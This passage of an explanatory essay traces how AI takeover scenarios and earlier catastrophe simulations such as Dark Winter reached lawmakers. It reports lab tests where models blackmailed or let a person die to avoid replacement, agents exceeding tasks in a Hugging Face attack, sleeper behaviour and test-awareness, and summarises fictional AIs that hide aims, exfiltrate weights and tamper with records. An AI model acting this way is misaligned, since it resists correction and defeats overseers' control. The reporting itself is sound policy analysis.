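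Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from the 1999 film *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines, and told his colleagues that the machines were a form of AGI. He cited a news report that OpenAI's chief scientist had wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. He announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI systems to obey the laws that apply to humans.

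Other members had been disturbed by laboratory experiments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and one of the three witnesses, described a test in which researchers had the company's Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional firm. They gave it emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs the model threatened to reveal the affair to avoid being replaced. Clark said that models from every major laboratory behaved similarly when tested, and that nobody had yet seen this outside an extreme experiment.

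Representative Neal Dunn had already read about the experiment in Clark's newsletter and asked whether he should worry that his computer could turn on him. Clark said no, because American companies study such behaviour and publish what they find. After hearing about hidden "sleeper" behaviour that is very hard to detect in a model, Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better. Krishnamoorthi raised another Anthropic test, in which an AI called Alex let a human called Kyle die because Kyle planned to replace it.

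These experiments also used invented companies and characters, but the AI's behavior in them was real. A member could describe one in a sentence and say it had happened, which was not possible with Agent-4, the fictional AI in AI 2027.

Another witness, Mark Beall, did much of the talking about superintelligence. He ran government affairs at the AI Policy Network and had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre. In his written statement, Beall (2025) told the committee that the United States was in two races with China, one of them for commercial dominance. At the hearing he described the other as a race towards superintelligence, in which humanity was running "against time". Representative Jill Tokuda drew on his testimony when she asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether an independent AI might then emerge that every country would have to deal with.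 Her question resembles the plot of AI 2027, in which the Chinese systems are also misaligned, but she credited Beall.

The most likely trace of the scenario is in a question from Nathaniel Moran, who later co-sponsored the kill-switch bill. He said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development and write their own rules, sometimes in ways that people could not control. AI 2027's plot depends on this development more than on any other, but Moran did not say where he had learned of it. Clark replied that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tried blackmail. Beall called the point at which an AI could build its successors the "red line in which the danger starts".

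Moran or a member of his staff might have read AI 2027. He might also have heard about automated research from a company such as Anthropic or from an advocacy group. Even a mention of 2027 would not identify the scenario as the source, because Clark expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027 and said the industry would need 50 gigawatts of power by 2027. Beall spoke of a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced systems might arrive before anyone was ready. Kokotajlo's group was one of several sources for that idea, and a legislator could pick it up without knowing any of them. Some concerns were also older than the scenario. Seth Moulton, who wanted an agreement like the Geneva Conventions to limit the most extreme military uses of AI, had published a newspaper article on the subject two years earlier.

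Most members who worried about losing control of AI still concluded that America had to win the race. Krishnamoorthi moved directly from *The Matrix* to the danger of China dominating AGI. Ritchie Torres wanted the urgency of the Manhattan Project because he thought the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the century's superpower. Moran asked what line the Chinese must not cross. Beall answered by describing a danger that would be the same in any country. Moran agreed, then repeated that the United States had to win.

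The third witness, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, worried that Americans would agonise over risks that he suspected nobody in China was discussing. Beall suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed near, provided each side could verify what the other was doing. That would have answered the objection Vance had raised the month before, but no member took up the suggestion.

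Transformer was cautiously optimistic about the hearing. It acknowledged that its optimism might be "wishful thinking" and noted that Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for a decade.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Kokotajlo gave evidence to Congress himself on 30 September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident had already drawn its attention. Earlier that month Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, had opened an investigation into OpenAI's handling of the breach. In a letter to the company's chief executive, obtained by Axios (*Scoop*, 2026), Hawley wrote that more AI experts were warning of existential risks.

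Kokotajlo (2026) published his five-minute talk to the subcommittee as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He told the senators he saw a 50% chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028, and he based the rest of his case on things that had already happened. The talk does not mention AI 2027 or present a dated sequence of events.

He began by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing each other to superintelligence and meant to get there by automating AI research. AI systems already wrote almost all the code at such companies, he said. About a thousand agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face, and he expected a company with automated research to have swarms hundreds of times larger. People who now manage AI workers would become more like a board of directors, dependent on explanations written by the AIs. He quoted an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who had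 admitted that he barely looked at raw code anymore.

He then cited the incident as evidence of misalignment. He argued that the agents knew they were exceeding their assigned task and did so anyway, although they had apparently received alignment training and had reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. He gave three reasons why such problems would become harder to notice. AI systems increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so their behaviour in tests will reveal less. Developers can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning. And the systems are becoming so good at hacking that they might hide evidence of what they have done.

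Several parts of this come from AI 2027, including the researchers who can no longer follow the work and the AIs that design their successors. But Kokotajlo could now begin with an attack that senators were already investigating. The attack supports his claim that current agents sometimes exceed their instructions. It is weaker support for his fear that later systems will conceal their aims for long periods, as Agent-4 does, because investigators found out about this attack. He still had to rely on forecasts for that part of the argument.

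He asked for far more transparency. METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents, with six days on the premises, which he compared to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to look into a worker's death and forbidding questions about the other dinosaur escapes. He also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating AI research. He said recent estimates suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for AI research and development. Cutting that to 10%, for example, would free about 40% of each company's total for safety research, useful products and lower prices, and would slow the race to automation.

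Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, had all agreed on the need to "pace the frontier", but Kokotajlo said they had yet to do it and that the government should intervene. He said the test of whether they were serious was whether the trend lines of progress towards automated research at Anthropic and OpenAI bent downwards.

Kokotajlo was asking the leading companies to put less of their computing power into the race. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, OpenBrain receives most of its rivals' computing power, so an official who had treated that ending as a plan would have concentrated the industry.

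He did not mention China in the talk, so he did not address Vance's reason for hesitating over a pause, which was that Beijing might carry on. Yet a cut on the scale he proposed would slow only American companies unless China agreed to something similar.

According to a viewer's comment under the published talk, Hawley also wanted AI companies to have clear legal liability for the harm they cause, which Kokotajlo considered necessary but insufficient. Liability takes effect after someone has suffered harm and a court has dealt with the case, and Kokotajlo feared that by then it might be too late to matter.

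## Which other AI stories reached governments?

In November 2017, more than seven years before AI 2027, diplomats met in Geneva for the first official United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which can identify and destroy targets without human control. Campaigners brought *Slaughterbots*, a short drama from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group that works on the dangers of powerful technologies. The film is set in a future where such weapons are cheap and common. In the opening scene, a small drone recognises a mannequin and "kills" it. Later, according to The Independent, swarms of drones carrying explosives use facial recognition, satellite positioning, and voting and social media data to choose people and pursue them.

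Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, presented the film on 13 November. He was hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which IBTimes UK's *Who is Stuart Russell?* describes as an alliance of non-governmental organisations from 28 countries. Cussins (2017) reports in *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* that Russell also appears at the end of the film to warn that the technology already exists and little time is left to act. The campaigners wanted the weapons banned before any army had deployed them.

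Russell chose a film because, as he complained in a statement to Gizmodo, ministers and military lawyers were "stuck in the 1950s", arguing about whether a machine could ever be truly autonomous. A viewer who has watched a drone hunt someone down can see the problem without a definition of autonomy. The team also avoided the word "drones" with the American delegation in mind. Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that it upset the American government and military when people used the word for autonomous weapons, because the Americans did not want their remotely piloted aircraft caught up in a treaty. The team came up with 10 or 15 other names, including "slaughterbots".

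The film got a lot of attention. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute, Publishes Critically Acclaimed Short-Film* (2017), from Russell's own research centre, CHAI, mentions coverage in the *Guardian* and discussion at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The film had much less effect on the talks. According to press reports gathered by Old Dominion University (2017), the diplomat chairing them ended the week with the assurance that "robots are not taking over the world", trying to head off criticism of slow progress. According to a headline from the following week, Russia told the UN not to try to stop it from building such weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a ban.

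The meeting produced an agreement on future work, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2018). But the talks were scheduled before the film came out, and such meetings usually lead to more talks. Four years later, campaigners were still asking for action on the same weapons, and the Future of Life Institute released a sequel, *if human: kill()*, ahead of another session in Geneva, with Russell again on the panel (CHAI, *Future of Life Institute*, 2021).

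### From an essay to a proposed Manhattan Project

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* was received more warmly in Washington. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information, and on 4 June he published the 165-page work online, describing the coming decade. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*, compares his ambition to that of George Kennan's "Long Telegram", the 1946 dispatch that alerted American leaders to the Soviet threat.

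The essay follows a dated storyline, though it has no characters or scenes. Aschenbrenner extends the curves that relate AI's abilities to computing power and data, arrives at AGI by 2027, and continues to superintelligence. He expects governments to start taking AI seriously along the way. According to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), his political forecast was that AI companies would merge voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions and democracies would form a coalition. Aschenbrenner claimed that only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI companies, could see this coming, and compared them to the few who understood in early 2020 how fast COVID would spread.

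Some readers disputed the date at once. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), published on the legal site Lawfare, argued that the case for 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The essay still spread. Ivanka Trump, Donald Trump's daughter, praised it on social media. According to Goldman, technology founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials passed it around. She does not name the officials, and many of her sources are anonymous, so this is weaker evidence than Vance's own statement that he had read a paper by Kokotajlo.

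Goldman's sources largely agree on why Aschenbrenner's essay spread. An AI governance specialist told her that he had packaged well what was already common wisdom inside the leading companies. A former OpenAI researcher said his story, in which America had to beat China and guard its AI better, was "very favorable to the mood of the moment". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, thought when he read the essay that some general would pick it up and decide to act on it.

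On 19 November 2024, 24 weeks after the essay appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, seemed to do just that. In the chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) of its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the commission asks Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Secretary of Defense would give the AI industry's supplies a "DX rating", which moves an order to the front of a supplier's queue.

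The commission's definition of AGI leaves the programme's target unclear. It describes systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that matches an ordinary professional could fit the first description, while the second is closer to superintelligence. A programme manager would need to know which one Congress was funding.

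Many people have connected the essay and the recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a government-run programme, mentions them in consecutive sentences. It says that Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years and that Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" brought the idea into the mainstream. The link is plausible, but the commission's own documents do not confirm it. The recommendation has no source note. The 185 notes from the one on a 2017 Go match to the one on China's position paper on military AI cite news reports, think tanks and Chinese government documents, but not Aschenbrenner. The commission says that the chapter draws on a hearing held in February 2024, four months before the essay came out, and on consultations with unnamed experts, any of whom may have read the essay.

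A commissioner, Michael Kuiken, has also told Axios (2025) that he proposed the idea. He explained that he had told his colleagues to assume China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than anyone had thought. This view is very close to Aschenbrenner's, although Kuiken could have reached it without reading Aschenbrenner.

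Kuiken's argument does not require China to be ahead, or even to be trying to build AGI. In its key findings, the commission puts the United States ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and describes China's results in AI as mixed. But if the premise is that the evidence may be incomplete, evidence of an American lead cannot count against it. The same reasoning would justify a race at any time against any capable rival.

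Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He acknowledged risks that the country would have to confront "along the way", but mainly answered that he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. The commission's recommendation covers contracts and supplies and does not mention control. Aschenbrenner had worked on the OpenAI team that looked for ways to control AI far smarter than people, and Goldman found that many safety researchers felt he had betrayed them by turning their case for caution into a sales pitch. Aaronson worried that people who wanted to speed up AI development whatever the consequences would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

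The newsletter Hyperdimensional doubted that the Manhattan Project, which made a handful of atomic bombs, was a good template for building AGI. But it took seriously Aschenbrenner's point about scale, which was that single data centres would cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion.

The commission can only advise, and in February 2025 its members were still presenting the proposal to lawmakers and officials. In a May 2026 post on his personal blog, Dubach judged that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay had come true or were on course, but that most of the political ones had not. Congress had not spent trillions, the companies had not merged, and the government had loosened export controls. Some of the forecasts have deadlines in 2027 or later, so this assessment could change.

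### When the audience is investors

Aschenbrenner launched a hedge fund alongside the essay, with the same name, to invest based on his forecast. It buys shares in companies that make chips, supply power and build infrastructure, and bets against industries that AI might leave behind. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by October. A friend, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, told Goldman that the fund was also a way to earn a credible voice in finance.

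The essay and the fund reinforced each other. Readers could see that the author had staked almost all his wealth on his story, and investors got a 165-page explanation of where their money was going. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025 and technology shares fell, a large fund reportedly kept its shares after one of its analysts said, "Leopold says it's fine." But his stake also gave him a financial interest in people believing the story, and a former OpenAI colleague objected to raising money on hype about AGI even if the hype was justified.

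In February 2026, Citrini Research, a firm that writes for investors, published a scenario memo that looks back from 2028 on an economic crisis. The crisis begins when AI replaces well-paid office workers, who then stop spending. Investors, unlike legislatures, can react to such a story within hours, even if they think it is unlikely. If they give it a 10% chance, and it would halve the value of a company's shares, the expected loss is 5%, which is reason enough to sell at yesterday's price. A fall in share prices after a scenario comes out is therefore weak evidence of how many investors believe it. Legislators usually have to vote for or against a law, so they can't make a small adjustment as investors can by selling a few shares.

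### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, tells an AI takeover story for the general public. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote it. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has worked on the dangers of superintelligence for over two decades, and Soares is its president. The first part of the book argues that a sufficiently smart AI would develop goals that conflict with ours and would win the conflict. The second part imagines how this might happen. A company trains an AI called Sable, which hides its intentions, gets copies of itself out of the company's control, and eventually releases an engineered disease that leaves people dependent on it for cures. In the third part, Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to agree on a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

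The book is deliberately blunt. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute thinks the public is tired of careful messages and may respond to a clear one, while other campaigners, according to a review in Astral Codex Ten, prefer a moderate tone that keeps them on good terms with governments and industry. The blunt approach attracted some readers with government experience. The book's website quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House national security aide, who called the case compelling and urged governments to act together, and Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, who recommended the book more briefly. Both men had already left office, and a book's authors choose which endorsements to publish.

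None of this praise is about Sable. Wolfsthal endorses the first part's argument that superhuman AI would almost certainly wipe out humanity. The publisher describes the story as "one possible extinction scenario", and the case for a halt does not depend on it. Critics also focused on the argument. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer for The Argument agreed with about half of what Yudkowsky and Soares say but thought they had proved much less than their book's title claims, because the conclusion needs two further premises that they never state.

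Other people brought the book's subject to the Senate. According to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026), Senator Sanders arranged an hour-long bipartisan briefing for 16 September 2026, exactly a year after the book was published. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark had called the book the most important of the decade, so he may have brought some of its reasoning to the briefing. But Sanders attributed the timing to the attention AI had received in recent weeks, after the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's response to it.

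In Britain, Lord Hunt asked about a moratorium close to the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, but he could have got the idea from ControlAI's campaign rather than from their book.

### Stories that stayed among specialists

Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), a post on a forum for AI safety researchers, is among the most discussed of the earlier AI takeover stories. In its first half, society hands more and more decisions to systems that are good at meeting measurable targets, and slowly loses the ability to pursue anything harder to measure. In the second half, some systems start to seek influence for its own sake, and many of them fail people at once during a crisis. Many researchers find this more believable than a sudden coup by one machine. But Christiano gives no year, country or company, and the change is so gradual that an official could not tell when to intervene.

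A date alone would probably not have brought Christiano's story to governments. Joshua Clymer's story, published in early 2025 shortly before AI 2027, describes an eventful AI takeover within two years. Kokotajlo's group, however, also had a professional website, a former OpenAI employee with a successful forecast behind him, and a *New York Times* columnist who wanted to interview him.

A well-known name is not enough for a scenario to reach governments either. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027. It runs month by month through 2027 and has China as the rival, but it changes two of AI 2027's assumptions. OpenBrain now has two American competitors only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists when its makers turn against it. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, wins over DeepCent's AI, and later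 posts its own weights across the internet so that dozens of governments can run it.

The story contains several ideas that an official might use. Congress makes companies hand their models to the Department of Energy for security tests, and the President orders two rival AIs to examine each other for hidden aims, though the results are ambiguous because Agent-4 has already tampered with its records. But a reader has to pick these ideas out of the plot, and has to know AI 2027 to see why the changes matter. The group no longer expected the 2027 dates but kept them so that it could compare the two stories properly. This is good experimental practice, but it would puzzle an official who took the dates as a forecast.

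### What the stories that travelled had in common

The table sets the stories that reached officials, or people close to them, beside Christiano's.

| Story | Date | Named rival | Request | Furthest documented response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Slaughterbots* | none, but "already exists" | none | treaty banning the weapons | screening at UN talks |
| *Situational Awareness* | AGI by 2027 | China | government-backed race, with better security | officials circulated it; a similar official recommendation followed |
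| AI 2027 | 2027 | China | none in the scenario | Vice President read it |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | none | none | worldwide halt | former officials endorsed it |
| *What Failure Looks Like* | none | none | none | discussion among researchers |

All four stories that reached governments came from people whom officials had some reason to trust or the press wanted to interview. Russell was a leading academic, and Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo had both worked at OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares relied more on endorsements. Including a date and a rival seems to have helped in Washington, since the two stories with both are the ones that serving officials reportedly passed around or said they had read. AI 2027 had no policy request that officials could readily adopt, and Vance came away from it with an open question about China. An official body could, however, put the idea of a Manhattan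 Project directly into a list of recommendations.

Five stories are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a fair sample, because officials read many things they never mention and journalists are more likely to notice a story with a date and an enemy. *Slaughterbots* also addressed a different audience, and naming a rival would have been a mistake because that rival would have been present and able to veto.

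The request also has to suit its recipient. By law the commission reports to Congress on how trade and economic relations with China affect national security, so a proposal to outrun China fit its job better than a proposal to make AI safe for everyone would have. The United States could start a race by itself, whereas the treaty Russell wanted and the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want both need agreement among governments that may not trust one another.

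## What did governments do after earlier simulations and stories of catastrophe?

Most of what AI scenarios describe has not happened, so nobody can yet check whether the officials who read them were better prepared. Older simulations and stories of catastrophe allow a check, because in some cases a real emergency followed. Officials have taken part in simulated epidemics, and a film alarmed one American president and a novel alarmed another. The best-documented case is Dark Winter, a tabletop exercise of June 2001 about a smallpox attack on the United States. Within 18 months, the American government had arranged to buy enough smallpox vaccine for the whole population and had announced a plan to vaccinate millions of health and emergency workers.

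### Two days at Andrews Air Force Base

Dark Winter took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at an air force base outside Washington. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*, the idea came from John Hamre, a former deputy defence secretary who headed the Center for Strategic and International Studies. He wanted former senior officials to work through a biological attack as if they were in office. Tara O'Toole and Tom Inglesby, of a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, designed the exercise with Randall Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a research organisation. An Oklahoma City institute for the prevention of terrorism paid for it.

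The players acted as the National Security Council, the president's main forum for security decisions. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. James Woolsey and William Sessions played the heads of the CIA and the FBI, which they had run in real life, and Frank Keating, the serving governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Working journalists, including Judith Miller of the *New York Times*, questioned Nunn at a mock press conference. Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school where O'Toole later worked, describes about 60 observers watching in the dark around a table lit like a stage. The players received memos listing the decisions they had to make and watched invented television reports. In one report, an expert explained the vaccine shortage and warned of "a very dark winter in America".

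The designers chose smallpox because almost nobody was protected against it. Americans had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and the World Health Organization had declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people it infected. In the story, terrorists infect 3,000 people in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, and the council learns of it about nine days later. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a news summary of the designers' own paper, describes the three meetings.

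By the first meeting, on a fictional 9 December, doctors had confirmed 20 cases in Oklahoma and suspected others in Georgia and Pennsylvania. Keating wanted vaccine for all 3.5 million Oklahomans within 72 hours, but the country had only 12 million doses for 280 million people. The council decided to tell the public everything and to vaccinate patients' contacts and front-line staff in the affected states, an approach called ring vaccination. It also kept back about a million doses for the armed forces.

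By the second meeting, six days later in the story, 2,000 people in 15 states were ill and 300 had died. Only 1.25 million doses of vaccine were left, and violence had broken out at some vaccination sites. The council ordered a crash programme to make more and accepted an offer from Russia. At the third meeting, on 22 December, there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, the vaccine had run out, and no more would arrive for at least four weeks. Health advisers told the players that they expected to contain the epidemic, but that in the worst case, with no new vaccine and no systematic containment, 3 million people could fall ill and 1 million die. The exercise ended with anonymous letters to newspapers demanding that American forces leave Saudi Arabia and the Gulf.

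The designers emphasised that the players had few options left once the vaccine ran out. They also found that hospitals had no spare capacity, that nobody had settled which powers belonged to Washington and which to the states, and that experienced leaders did not understand epidemics. Keating told the others that governors would not let them "make our states leper colonies". John White, a former deputy defence secretary who played the defence secretary, said afterwards that he had been tentative for much of the game because the questions were so unfamiliar.

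### The order for 300 million doses

Dark Winter had a modest effect in the eleven weeks between the exercise and 11 September. Nunn told a House hearing in July 2001 that "our lack of preparation is a real emergency", and Senators Mary Landrieu and Pat Roberts decided to hold a hearing of their own. But bioterrorism remained a subject for narrow policy circles, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002). In the same month as the exercise, the committee of outside experts that advises the government on vaccination rated the risk of a deliberate smallpox release as low. It recommended vaccinating only laboratory workers in advance, according to the National Academies' *Policy Context of Smallpox Preparedness*.

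Two earlier scenarios drew far less of a response than Dark Winter did in the autumn of 2001. O'Toole published a written scenario, *Smallpox* (1999), to provoke discussion of how institutions would cope with an attack. *Lessons learned from a full-scale bioterrorism exercise* (Hoffman and Norton, 2000) describes Operation Topoff, a much larger exercise in May 2000, in which officials and hospital staff in Denver dealt with a simulated release of plague that caused more than 2,000 imaginary cases.

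After the attacks of 11 September, Vice President Dick Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis "Scooter" Libby, showed him a video of Dark Winter. WFAE's *Excerpt* (2008), from Jane Mayer's book *The Dark Side*, reports that Cheney was so struck by it that he insisted on a briefing for the whole National Security Council on 20 September. Mayer relies partly on unnamed officials, but other accounts agree that Cheney saw the video and received briefings. Larsen, one of the designers, described at the time a White House meeting at which Cheney asked what a biological weapon looked like.

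The accounts differ more on what happened next. According to *Pitt Med*, the government ordered new vaccine within a week of O'Toole's briefing of Cheney. According to *America scrambles for antidotes and vaccines* (Usborne, 2001), a report from that October, President Bush agreed to this on 4 October, the day doctors in Florida diagnosed the first victim of the anthrax letters. On 22 October the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, was still negotiating with drug companies for 300 million doses. The magazine's version gives the designers more credit, but the slower one is more likely because Usborne reported it during the negotiations.

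The order built on a contract that the Clinton administration had signed in 2000 with a British company, Acambis, for 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine. NNBW's *A growing consensus U.S. unprepared for bioterrorism* reports that the doses were due in 2004 and that in October 2001 the Bush administration moved the date up to 2002. By March 2002 Acambis had a contract for 209 million doses, and officials planned to stretch the old stock by diluting it.

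Landrieu and Roberts held their hearing on Dark Winter on 25 October 2001, while investigators were still finding anthrax in Washington and the senators had lost the use of their usual rooms. In her written statement, published in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Dark Winter Scenario and Bioterrorism* (2002), Landrieu said the exercise's timing appeared prescient. But the exercise described a contagious disease released in shopping malls, whereas the anthrax was not contagious and was sent through the post.

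Senator Carl Levin, who had talked with Bush about vaccinating the whole country, tried to estimate how many people the vaccine would kill. He said that if one person in 1,000 died from it, vaccinating 100 million people would kill 10,000, but the correct figure at that rate is 100,000. The rate was also far too high, since Usborne gives about one in 1,000 as the frequency of serious reactions of any kind, not just deaths. Levin had just seen a riveting film about the danger of smallpox, but he didn't understand the danger of the vaccine nearly as well.

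### Half a million volunteers

After buying vaccine for everyone, the government still had to decide whether to give it to anyone before an attack. Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination in advance because he doubted that the health department could vaccinate people fast enough once an outbreak had started. Bush worried about killing healthy people with a vaccine against a disease that no longer existed. Jerome Hauer later opposed universal vaccination as a health official, even though he had taken part in Dark Winter, playing the head of the federal emergency agency. *Germ Warfare*, an opinion piece in HuffPost, reports that he complained of pressure from Cheney's office.

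In June 2002 the expert committee recommended smallpox vaccination only for the teams that would investigate and treat the first cases, and its chairman suggested vaccinating at most 20,000 people. Within three weeks the *New York Times* reported a plan to vaccinate half a million. *How Did the Smallpox Vaccination Program Come About?* (Rose 2006) draws on interviews with nearly 20 officials from the committee, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and local health departments. One CDC official told Rose that people at the highest level had decided on a programme before they asked the committee for advice. The minutes of the June meeting record an increase in the perceived risk since September 2001, but no sign that the threat itself had grown.

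Bush announced the programme on 13 December 2002. The first stage would vaccinate some 500,000 volunteer health workers within 30 days. The second would extend the offer to up to 10 million people, including police and firefighters, and the third to any member of the public who asked.

Nearly a month after the first shipments, 7,000 people had come forward, or 1.4% of the first-stage target. The administration still moved on to the second stage. By the end of 2003 the total was roughly 39,000, under 8% of the first-stage target, and the programme had stalled.

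Health workers had several reasons to refuse the smallpox vaccine. The government had not arranged compensation for anyone it harmed, leaving them to claim from state schemes that often resisted paying. In March 2003 the CDC began reporting heart problems among people who had received the vaccine. Nurses' and other unions advised their members against it. Officials also did not share their intelligence on smallpox, and many in the health professions suspected that the programme had more to do with the coming war in Iraq. Rose's interviewees also linked the programme to the war, though he found little in the public record on how the cabinet discussed the matter.

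CDC officials later argued that the programme had produced enough vaccinated staff to respond to an outbreak. They had a point, because a plan favoured by J. Michael Lane, a former head of the agency's smallpox eradication programme, called for about 40,000 vaccinated responders. The government had reached that number, but its original target was much larger.

### The dispute over ten new cases

Lane also disputed the assumption that made Dark Winter so frightening, which was that each patient would infect ten more people. The designers took that figure from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973. The worst-case total of 3 million is the 3,000 first cases multiplied by ten three times. The table shows how that total changes with the number of people each patient infects, if everything else stays the same.

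| New cases per patient | First round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 throughout | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 |
| 5 throughout | 15,000 | 75,000 | 375,000 |
| 10 at first, then 3 | 30,000 | 90,000 | 270,000 |
| 10 throughout | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

In Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat*, Lane says that a smallpox patient rarely infected more than two or three people, most of whom had been exposed for a long time. By the time patients became infectious, they were usually too ill to leave their beds. He called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate the sick effectively. Another National Academies volume gives a slightly higher figure, saying that a patient seldom infected as many as five others even in the seasons when smallpox spread most easily.

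Those who favoured wider vaccination pointed to exceptions. In 1970 a man who returned to Germany from Pakistan infected 19 people in a hospital, including one who had only stepped into the lobby by mistake. In 1963 a traveller from India set off an outbreak of 99 further cases in Poland before anyone identified the disease. The historical averages also came largely from populations with more immunity than Americans had in 2001.

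An estimate published in *Nature* that December falls between the two sides. Gani and Leach, of a British government laboratory, expected each patient to cause four to six new cases in the community, but 10 to 12 before health authorities recognised the disease, according to CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001). Ten is therefore a reasonable figure for the start of a surprise attack, but it is hard to defend for later rounds, once doctors can recognise the disease. In the third row of the table, where the number drops from ten to three after the first round, the final total is less than a tenth of the designers' worst case.

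O'Toole and her colleagues wrote that their assumptions were not meant as definitive predictions, and the advisers in the story expected to contain the epidemic. Margaret Hamburg, who played the health secretary, told the Senate that it was a worst-case simulation. Later accounts did not always include these qualifications. *Scientific American* describes Dark Winter as predicting up to a million deaths, and reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the real defence secretary, referred to it a number of times. Before the Iraq war, an op-ed from Harvard's Belfer Center cited it alongside a Tom Clancy novel in discussing what Saddam Hussein could do with smallpox.

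The anthropologist Ronald Barrett also criticised the designers' use of a 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia as a precedent. The government there had imposed a nationwide quarantine and vaccinated the population. Barrett points out that the disease mainly struck marginalised Kosovan Albanians with poor public health services, which made it harder to control. Officials who relied only on Dark Winter's version would not have learned that neglect contributed to the unrest and quarantine.

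### What the attacks of 2001 explain

The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed led to most of the new biodefence money and the speed of the government's response. Rose calls the letters the catalyst and reports that the health department's spending on civilian biodefence rose from $271 million to nearly $3 billion in a single year. In 2004 Congress went further with Project BioShield, which set aside money to buy drugs and vaccines with no commercial market. *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, a history of these policies, traces them to both 11 September and the letters.

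The attacks explain the choice of smallpox less well, because neither hijacked aircraft nor anthrax gave any particular reason to fear it. Officials had other reasons for concern, including the Soviet Union's secret production of smallpox as a weapon and suspicions about Iraq. But they turned to smallpox vaccine in the same weeks that they were watching a video about running out of it. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication of smallpox and was advising Thompson, said that a spate of briefings after Dark Winter had made many people realise how serious an epidemic would be.

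Libby played this down, telling the *Washington Post*: "It's a dramatic briefing, but we were well on this road already." *Germ Boys and Yes Men*, an opinion piece by Scahill, a critic, includes the quotation and describes Cheney and Libby as preoccupied with biological weapons since the 1991 Gulf War. Libby had a motive for saying it, since an administration would rather be seen to act on intelligence than on a video, but the Acambis contract shows he was at least partly right.

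Cheney had also spent weeks of the 1980s in secret drills for governing after a nuclear war, according to Mayer, so he was used to taking imagined disasters seriously. He saw the video after 11 September, and was already alarmed when Libby showed him what might come next. Vance, by contrast, read his scenario a year before a real AI model alarmed him. Dark Winter probably did more to direct the response than to cause it.

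### A film, a novel and two presidents

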